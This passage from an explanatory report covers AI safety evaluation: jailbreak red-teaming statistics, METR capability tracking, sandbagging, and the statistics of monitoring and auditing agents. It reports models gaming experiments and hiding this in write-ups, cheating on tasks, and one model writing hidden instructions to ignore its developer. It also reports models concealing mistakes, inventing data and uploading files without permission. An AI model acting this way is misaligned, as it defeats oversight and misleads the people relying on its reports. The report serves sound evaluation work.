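The successor's record has the same limitation. Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final cascade in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The older design with separate classifiers had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have about a 32% chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts. The official programme found no universal jailbreaks of the cascade without a probe in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside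 the programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Automated attackers are improving, which makes old test results less reliable. Alfano and colleagues compared two of them on the same 100 harmful tasks, against the same model with the same defences. Within 256 queries per task, an established method succeeded on 54% of the tasks and their new method on 84%. The new method reached a 50% success rate within 30 queries per task, while the older one needed 131. A company that had tested its agent only with the older method would have considerably underestimated the agent's weaknesses.

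The result of an exercise also depends on what counts as success. In Anthropic's two-month programme, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. They found that some long answers scored well because they covered a lot of material, even though they weren't very useful. Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, one jailbreak reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

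Outsiders and developers may disagree about whether a particular attack succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the published outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Settling such disputes requires access to the original records and an agreed standard for harm, and the developer usually controls both.

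Most of these exercises tested chatbots with a fixed list of questions about weapons. The refund company needs to know whether a stranger can get money, so it has to test the complete agent with its own tools, payment limits and staff. It should also record how long each successful attack took to find, as a rough guide to the effort a fraudster would need. That estimate applies only to the version tested.

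## Repeated tests for rapid gains in capability

Like a red-team result, an approval applies only to the version tested. Input checks cannot detect a gain in capability such as the refund agent's new access to the accounting system, because the emails it receives stay the same. Action monitoring would detect the gain only once the agent used it, possibly on a real supplier's account. To find out earlier, the company has to test what the agent can do, and repeat the tests whenever its capabilities may have changed.

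### How an approved agent gets stronger

The most obvious cause is a new model version, which a vendor may introduce without changing the product's name.

The same model can also do more with better tools, better prompts or more computing time. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews improvements made after a model's main training and estimates how much training compute would have produced the same gain. For most techniques it was over five times the original amount, and for some over 20 times, although any extra training typically used under 1% of the original run's compute. These figures describe models that are now several generations old. But the refund company can still get a stronger agent without its vendor changing anything, for instance by letting the model reason about each email for ten minutes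 instead of one.

Finally, an agent can improve while it works. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into five stages. In the last one, learning, the agent updates its memory, its search indexes or even the policy by which it chooses actions. The paper lists such "self-evolving agents" among the field's open challenges. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on what has worked. After three months, the notes may explain how to get a rejected payment through the accounting system, which the agent could not do in its approval tests. Nobody has released or installed anything that would prompt the company to test again.

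### Setting up a repeated test

The company runs a fixed set of tasks on the version it is about to approve and keeps the results as a baseline. It repeats the tests on a schedule, such as every three months, and after triggers such as a new model or tool. Before each round, it writes down a forecast and the result that would count as an alarm. Without a forecast, staff can explain away almost any result as normal progress.

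The tests should include some tasks that the company does not want the agent to be able to do. In a copy of the accounting system that contains no real money, a tester could ask the agent to change a supplier's bank details or to get around the 200-euro limit. If the agent succeeded in 10% of attempts when it was approved and now succeeds in 60%, the company can no longer rely on any safeguard that assumed the agent would usually fail.

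The company also has to test the agent as staff use it, with its current prompts, tools and notes. Testing a fresh installation would miss anything the agent had learned in use. Running the tasks once with the notes and once without would show how much the notes contribute.

Small sets of tasks reveal only large gains. Suppose there are 50 tasks and both versions succeed about half the time. At the usual 95% level, the difference between their success rates must exceed

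$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}}\approx 0.196$$

or about 20 percentage points. If the approved version solved 25 tasks, the new one has to solve about 35 before the company can rule out chance with this confidence. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take nearly 770 tasks. Even a true gain of 20 points would cross the line only about half the time, because chance lowers the measured gain as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain has to be about 28 points.

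This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both versions attempt the same 50 tasks and get different results on only 10 of them, the required difference falls to about 12 points. Running each task several times also helps, but only for tasks on which the agent's success varies between runs.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known series of repeated capability tests. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

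METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Its staff then connect the model to tools, adjust the set-up using a small group of practice tasks, and run the model six times on each of the main tasks. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

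METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability that a model completes a task of length t is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. This is an average over tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

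In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, growth over six months and over a year is

$$2^{6/3.6}\approx 3.2,\qquad 2^{12/3.6}\approx 10$$

A company that always uses the newest model and tests it twice a year could therefore find that the time horizon has more than tripled between tests. One that keeps the same model version will see less change, because METR's trend mainly reflects new models.

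The curve also shows whether 50 tasks are enough to notice this. Suppose every task is as long as the approved model's time horizon, so that the model solves half of them, and that it would solve 80% of tasks a fifth as long. After six months on the trend, a new model would solve about 73%, a gain of 23 points, which is just over the threshold of 20. After three months it would solve about 62%, a gain the company could not distinguish from chance. If the company compares each quarter's result only with the quarter before, it may never raise an alarm, so it should also compare every result with the approved model's. Repeated comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm, but the betting-based tests described earlier can control it.

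### Why the measurement is getting harder

A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. In the same example, the newest model would solve about 95% of the tasks after 18 months and only 98% after two years, even though the time horizon would have tripled again in those six months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task collection from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks, but these are expensive to prepare. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

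Replacing the tasks can change a model's score even when the model has not changed. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, between METR's two task collections, while the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell 57%. METR had re-tested 14 older models on the new collection, so it could separate this effect from real progress. The refund company should likewise run the approved version of its agent on any new tasks. Otherwise, if the new tasks are harder, it may wrongly conclude that the agent has become weaker.

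The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about 2.9-fold or 3.6-fold every six months. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

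### An alarm that depends on the rule

A case from early 2026 shows how much the definition of an alarm matters. In January, the longest time horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% range from about 15 to 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours.

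If time horizons had kept doubling every six and a half months, roughly the long-run rate, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 6.5 hours. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, nearly double that forecast, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A rule that compares the best estimate with the forecast would have raised an alarm, but a rule that requires the whole interval to exceed the forecast would not. The second rule is likely to miss real gains when agents can already complete nearly all the test tasks, which is also when gains may matter most. A company could run more tests when the best estimate exceeds the forecast and restrict the agent when the whole interval does.

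By March, Cotra, who had joined METR, thought the January forecast was much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, close to the forecast's median of 24. They used new tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a single surprising measurement had predicted the rest of the year poorly.

### Testing whether AI can do AI research

Forecasts use past growth rates to estimate future ones. These estimates could be wrong if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so evaluators have begun to test research ability directly.

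*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and no internet access. The models had to invent a better way to train a language model after its main training. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this technique.

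On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15%, which Sol apparently achieved by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up. An evaluator who relied on the models' summaries would have recorded a much larger gain in capability.

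The test is also hard to repeat. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score, but it probably based its method on a partial copy of the human technique from its training data. Its score cannot show how much better it is at inventing things. The test also covered only one discovery, so a failure is weak evidence about other kinds of research. Any published set of tasks can lose its value by appearing in training data, so the refund company should keep its tasks private and replace some of them regularly.

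Tests by METR also show more progress on tasks where software can check the answer. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. Progress in research judgement is less clear. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

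METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used unusual access to internal information to examine whether AI is already speeding up its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, though with wide uncertainty. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If a doubling time of 3.6 months halved, six months between tests would allow tenfold growth instead of 3.2-fold.

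### Benchmarks and ordinary work

A model with a time horizon ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as useful, or as dangerous, in a particular job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work depends on earlier conversations and has no automatic score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index, met the standard it sets for its employees.

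Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026.

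This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of how an agent will perform at work, but a weaker reason to ignore the trend. Internal tasks are messier, but an agent that makes unauthorised payments does not have to satisfy an employer, and it may need to succeed only once in several attempts. The refund company still needs to test the agent on its own tasks, and it can use METR's trend to decide how soon to repeat those tests.

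### Are sudden jumps real?

Testing on a schedule works best if abilities grow gradually. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases in which abilities apparently grew abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, performance stayed near zero or near random guessing as models grew, then rose steeply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

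Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a completely correct result counts. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=p^{10}$$

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 90% and then to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 35% and then to 60%. Scoring each step separately would show gradual improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues examined apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. They also noted that small tests can hide weak abilities. A model that succeeds 1% of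 the time has about a 60% chance of failing all of 50 attempts, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it cannot do the task.

The objection does not explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the model's general prediction error fell below a certain value, even when they used scores that change smoothly.

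More recent evidence mostly concerns progress over time rather than model size. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 in 2024, but saw no very large jumps. An analysis by Epoch AI likewise found a steeper trend, not a sudden break, on three measures. The acceleration was mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because software can check the answers.

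The choice of scale still matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with the time people need. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose underlying ability improved at a constant pace would seem to improve suddenly as its time horizon rose from three minutes to 30.

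Smooth averages can also hide abrupt changes on single tasks. On about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time, so an agent could gain the ability to change bank details from one version to the next while the overall trend stayed regular. That would be a real jump for the refund company, whatever its cause, because a payment either goes through or it doesn't. The company can get earlier warning by recording how many steps of a forbidden task the agent completes, as well as whether it finishes. If the agent used to fail at the second of ten steps and now fails at the ninth, the company should act before the next version arrives.

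### When developers have to test again

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods. It also promised tests every three months to catch improvements in further training and tools. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Version 3.0, from February 2026, put more weight on published Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to issue every three to six months.

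Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 framework, the company reassesses an updated model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework included a twofold increase in effective compute as a trigger for testing, but the April 2025 version instead describes the events that trigger it.

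The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories define their own trigger points for lighter evaluations, for example by time, training compute or the tools a model can use. They also write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office and must update it when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training, new tools or more computing time per task have materially changed the model's capabilities.

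| Framework | Events that trigger new tests or a new assessment | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Three months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold increase in effective compute | Three months of further training progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements |
| OpenAI, 2025 | New frontier model, much more capable agent, or significant change in how people can use a model | No fixed interval |
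| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Developer's own trigger points, and any change that undermines the Model Report | Six months for the report on a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |

Compute triggers are easy to check, but they miss gains from tools, prompts and memory, which need no new training run. Triggers that describe events can cover those gains, but somebody has to judge whether a change is "significant", often before testing it. The Code partly addresses this problem. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report must finish the assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

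A fixed interval between tests also allows more growth as progress speeds up. When Anthropic chose a three-month interval in 2023, METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months implied growth of around 35% between tests. A six-month interval at the late-2026 rate implies growth of 220%. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because new models usually trigger their own tests and scheduled tests are mainly needed to catch improvements around an existing model.

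None of these rules covers what happened at the refund company. The vendor's model did not change when the IT department connected it to the accounting system, and the vendor may never have learned of the connection. The company needs its own trigger for repeating the tests, such as a rule that staff must run them again before giving the agent a new tool or permission.

### When a test understates ability

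A good test result shows that an agent can do something, provided that it did not cheat, but a poor result may only mean that the testers did not draw out its full ability. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it includes choosing the prompts, tools and computing time. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse on the same tasks. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Users who later find a better set-up than the testers did can therefore have a stronger agent than the one that was tested.

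The Code of Practice asks developers to elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic misusers could. For the refund company, a reasonable minimum is to give the agent at least as much time and as many tools in the tests as it has in daily use. The company would also investigate failures, because an agent that fails a test due to an expired password may still be able to change bank details.

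A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as increasingly common. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would make repeated tests look reassuring while the model's real ability grew. METR looked for this in GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether anything might make the results misleading.

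Because written reasoning can mislead, the refund company should also compare test results with the agent's daily work. If the agent fails at multi-step look-ups in the tests but routinely completes similar ones for customers, the company should not rely on its failures at the forbidden tasks as evidence that it can't do them.

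## Records from monitored systems in everyday use

Hospitals used machine learning to raise alarms years before companies began monitoring AI agents. Some run a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a doctor or nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted these alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

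Live records add to experiments mainly by capturing situations that test designers could not have anticipated. Nobody could have included COVID-19 in a test set in 2018, for example. OpenAI makes the same point on its alignment blog about language models, whose "unknown unknowns" appear only once people use them for everything they actually want. Live records also partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests and behaving differently in them.

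The rise in sepsis alerts was far too large to be chance. If alerts were independent, a daily total of 953 would typically vary by about √953, or 31. Real alerts cluster, so the normal variation is larger, but the total rose by 410. A company can track its own alarm count in the same way with very little effort. The refund company's monitor raises about 14 alarms a day. A 43% rise would be hard to notice on any one day, but over 30 days it would increase the count from about 419 to 599, and chance alone would usually change it by only about 20.

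However, the count does not show why alerts rose. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct. The model may also have mistaken other effects of the disease for sepsis. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a 2024 review, mentions a widely used sepsis-alerting system that had to be switched off during the pandemic because it could not adapt to the changing mix of patients. Switching it off stopped any correct alerts as well as the false ones.

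### Counting missed cases

To tell these explanations apart, a hospital has to know which patients had sepsis, including those who set off no alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study, applied a standard definition of sepsis to the records of 31,951 hospital stays, whether or not the patient had set off an alert, and found 1,049 cases. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published rates.

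| | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | 650 | 399 |
| No sepsis | 3,830 | 27,070 |

About one in seven alerts was correct, a figure that can be calculated from the alerts alone. Calculating that the model detected only 62% of cases also requires the 399 patients in the other column. The study found that 98.5% of stays without an alert were free of sepsis, but the figure for all stays was already 96.7%.

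The same arithmetic shows that the pandemic alert counts alone can't distinguish a rise in sepsis from a rise in false alarms. Suppose 3.6% of patients have sepsis, and a model flags 62% of them and 7% of everyone else, or about 9% of all patients. That share could rise to 21% because a quarter of the patients now have sepsis, in which case about 75% of alerts are correct and the hospital needs more doctors. It could also rise to 21% because the false-alarm rate has gone from 7% to 19.5%, in which case only about 11% of alerts are correct and the hospital needs a different model.

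Results from one group of hospitals may not hold elsewhere. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, independent researchers tested the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model and found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

Live records can also show what people do after an alarm and what happens to patients afterward, which a benchmark of detection rates cannot. The same review describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, that covered over 590,000 patient encounters. Among patients with alerts, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours than when they left the alert unaddressed. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the patients rather than the speed of the response.

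The refund company is less likely than a hospital to find out what its monitoring missed. Sepsis usually shows up in a patient's later test results, regardless of who was watching at the time, but a 40-euro refund to a plausible account may never be noticed.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 on a monitor that OpenAI had run for five months on the coding agents its staff use. The monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them triggered alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests by staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

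That is at most about one moderate alert in 10,000 sessions. Like the refund company's alarm count, this figure does not measure how often the agents misbehave, and it would look equally reassuring even if the monitor missed half of the misconduct.

OpenAI did have a partial check on missed cases. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as some that nobody had reported. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If the monitor detects a share d of cases, and employees independently report m of them, the chance that it caught all m is

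$$d^{\,m}$$

With 10 reports, a monitor with a detection rate of 74% would have a 5% chance of a perfect record. With 30 reports, a monitor with a detection rate of about 90% would have the same chance. The reports are also unlikely to be independent of the monitor's detections, because employees tend to notice conspicuous misconduct, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect.

The March system reviewed sessions after they had happened. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system intended to let people intervene before an incident escalates. The first layer is activation probes, the second is a language model reviewer, the third is an investigative agent, and the fourth is an automated investigation, while people handle the response.

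At the refund company, the reviewing model might pass an odd payment to an investigating agent, which could look up the order, the customer's earlier emails and other payments to the same account. An employee would then get a short file on each of perhaps a hundred cases instead of 5,095 alarms with no context.

As in any cascade, later layers cannot catch a session that the first layer failed to flag. A simple remedy is to also give the reviewer a random sample of unflagged sessions. The reviewer can then check the probe as well as filter the sessions it flags.

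OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are cases that somebody noticed, so they are likely to be easier to detect than average. A company knows how many simulated attacks it planted, so it can calculate a detection rate. If the refund company planted 60 fraudulent emails and its monitor caught 57, the estimated rate would be 95%, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 99%. But that estimate applies only to the kinds of fraud the company thought to plant. An audit of real traffic is the only one of the four methods that can find something nobody had in mind.

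OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats deployment monitoring as one of several kinds of evidence, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, each with its own shortcomings.

### Other signals from live use

The post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a different source of information, users' reactions when a model fails to help them. These reactions often reveal the failure, sometimes without the user realising that anything has gone wrong. A reasoning model can read the whole interaction, interpret the reactions and try to work out what the first model did wrong. For example, if a customer of the refund company writes "I only wanted a new cup", that is evidence that a full refund was a mistake, even if the customer never complains.

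This signal is at least partly independent of tool-call monitoring, so it is a useful second check. It works best when the agent's mistake inconveniences the person it is dealing with. A fraudster who receives a stranger's refund will not object, and the stranger may not write in for weeks.

An activation probe requires its builders to decide in advance what to look for in a model's internal state. Anthropic has been working on a way to avoid this, and has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text using what it calls natural language autoencoders. Someone reading that text might notice something nobody had built a probe for. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools were forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

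That caution seems right, because the translation is itself a model's output. It can be fluent and wrong, and a person cannot check it by reading the original numbers. It is more useful as a reason to investigate a session than as proof of what happened in it.

### Auditing sessions that raised no alarm

The most direct way to estimate missed deviations is to read randomly chosen sessions that the monitor did not flag. If a share p of unflagged sessions deviate, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no deviation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an employee of the refund company reads 3,000 and finds nothing wrong. The highest rate that is compatible with this result, at the 95% confidence level, is the solution of

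$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. A rate of 0.1% is 1,000 sessions in a million. At five minutes per session, the employee has spent 250 hours showing that the agent probably goes wrong unnoticed no more than about 1,000 times a year.

In the earlier example, the monitor missed only five deviations among 994,905 unflagged sessions. A sample of 3,000 has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them, so the audit will almost certainly find nothing. The company then knows that the monitor caught 95 deviations, but can only conclude that it missed between zero and about 1,000. The true detection rate is 95%, but the company can only infer from the audit that the rate is above about 9%. To rule out as many as five remaining deviations with the same confidence, staff would have to read about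 45% of the unflagged sessions, or nearly 450,000.

The limit depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of sessions. This is a problem for large developers, because even a low rate of missed deviations can add up to many. If OpenAI's monitor had covered 20 million sessions, and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions contained no deviations, the monitor could still have missed about 20,000.

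If the refund company's employee finds one deviation in the sample of 3,000, the best estimate is about 330 missed cases in the year, with an upper limit of about 1,570. The employee may also overlook some deviations. If a careful reader recognises only 70% of deviations, finding none in the sample limits the true rate to about 0.14% instead of 0.1%.

The company can do better by sampling some sessions more heavily than others, as long as it knows each session's chance of selection. Suppose 20,000 unflagged sessions scored just below the alarm threshold. The employee reads 2,000 of these, or one in 10, and 1,000 of the other 975,000, or one in 975. Each deviation found in the first group counts as 10 missed cases, and each one found in the second counts as 975. The total is an unbiased estimate of all missed cases. If most of them lie just below the threshold, it is much more precise than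 an estimate from a plain random sample.

But this plan is worse at finding deviations that look entirely normal to the monitor. If the employee finds nothing in the second group, the upper limit on deviations there is still 0.3%, or roughly 2,900 sessions. Audits therefore need to include a reasonable number of sessions from the least suspicious-looking traffic, but reviewing them is tedious and easy to cut when reviewers keep finding nothing.

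Another option is to sample by possible harm. Suppose 30,000 unflagged sessions ended in a refund of more than 150 euros. If the employee reads 3,000 of them and finds nothing wrong, probably no more than about 30 of the 30,000 are bad. The company still knows little about small refunds, but it has a useful upper estimate of how many bad sessions there were among the large ones, where it could lose the most money.

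### Searching old logs

A company that keeps its logs can also count some of the cases its monitoring missed. If the refund company discovers a new type of injection in June, it can write a signature for it, run that over the sessions since January and find, say, 12 earlier cases. The search takes little staff time because a program does most of the reading. But it only finds cases that resemble the known one, so the count is a minimum.

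Developers published several such findings from their own records in 2026. In September, after its models had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents. The earliest dated from October 2025, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. In others, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing data or uploaded files to public websites without permission.

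Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that all six cases happened during training or evaluation, so they are weak evidence of how often the models misbehave for customers. Even within OpenAI, the frequency is hard to judge from 27 summaries without knowing how many the company searched. The cases do show that these behaviours occur outside artificial tests of monitors, and they are realistic examples for improving those monitors.

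The number of published incidents also depends on the procedure for publishing them. Under rules that OpenAI announced with the six cases, any employee can flag a suspected incident for review by safety and alignment teams. The company intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other organisations take longer. Fried and Sabin quote Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, as saying that no industry-wide framework sets explicit disclosure standards.

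If OpenAI publishes more incidents next year, its models may have become worse, its monitors may have improved, or its employees may have learned to use the new procedure. The hospitals' rising alert counts were hard to interpret for the same reason. Comparing two developers is even harder, because the one that searches its logs more thoroughly will appear to have less reliable models.

### Agents outside the developer's view

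OpenAI can read everything its own coding agents do on its own computers. Few other agents run under such close observation by the model's developer. When the refund agent uses a hosted model, the vendor can in principle see the text that passes through the model, including requests to use tools, but not whether a payment reached the right person. If the company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the vendor sees nothing unless the company sends it records.

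*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the best available source on the tools that agents use. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford, studied 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, for example to search a database or send an email.

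A language model sorted the tools into those that read information, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Human experts agreed with its classifications 81% of the time. The last kind, which Stein calls action tools, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use over the 16 months. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions.

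General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, made up 14% of tools but 45% of downloads. These tools are harder to monitor by checking actions against a list, because a log entry such as "click the mouse", unlike "pay refund", could refer to almost anything. The monitor also needs a record of what was on the screen.

Some companies publish official servers for their own services. Stein counts 8,469 tools from these servers, under 5% of all tools, but the servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The other 33 million downloads, or 42%, were of servers that Stein did not classify as official. Many of these servers come from individual programmers who have no monitoring team and cannot see how people use their software.

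Stein measured use by downloads, which count installations and not how often agents used a tool, so the 42% figure is not the share of agent activity that goes unmonitored. An agent may use one downloaded server once and another thousands of times a day. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download data, and the figures leave out connectors built into chatbots and many servers that run remotely. A company may also carefully monitor an agent that uses an unofficial server. The data do show that a great deal of the software through which agents act is outside the model developers' control.

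Counts of the tools available to agents can still give early warning of a rapid capability gain. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein also tracked tools for financial transactions in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Well before any bank reported a loss, a regulator could use such counts to see that agents were gaining the ability to move money.

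New tools are also appearing faster than people can review them. The share of new servers built with visible help from AI rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Stein's method detects only AI help that left a label.

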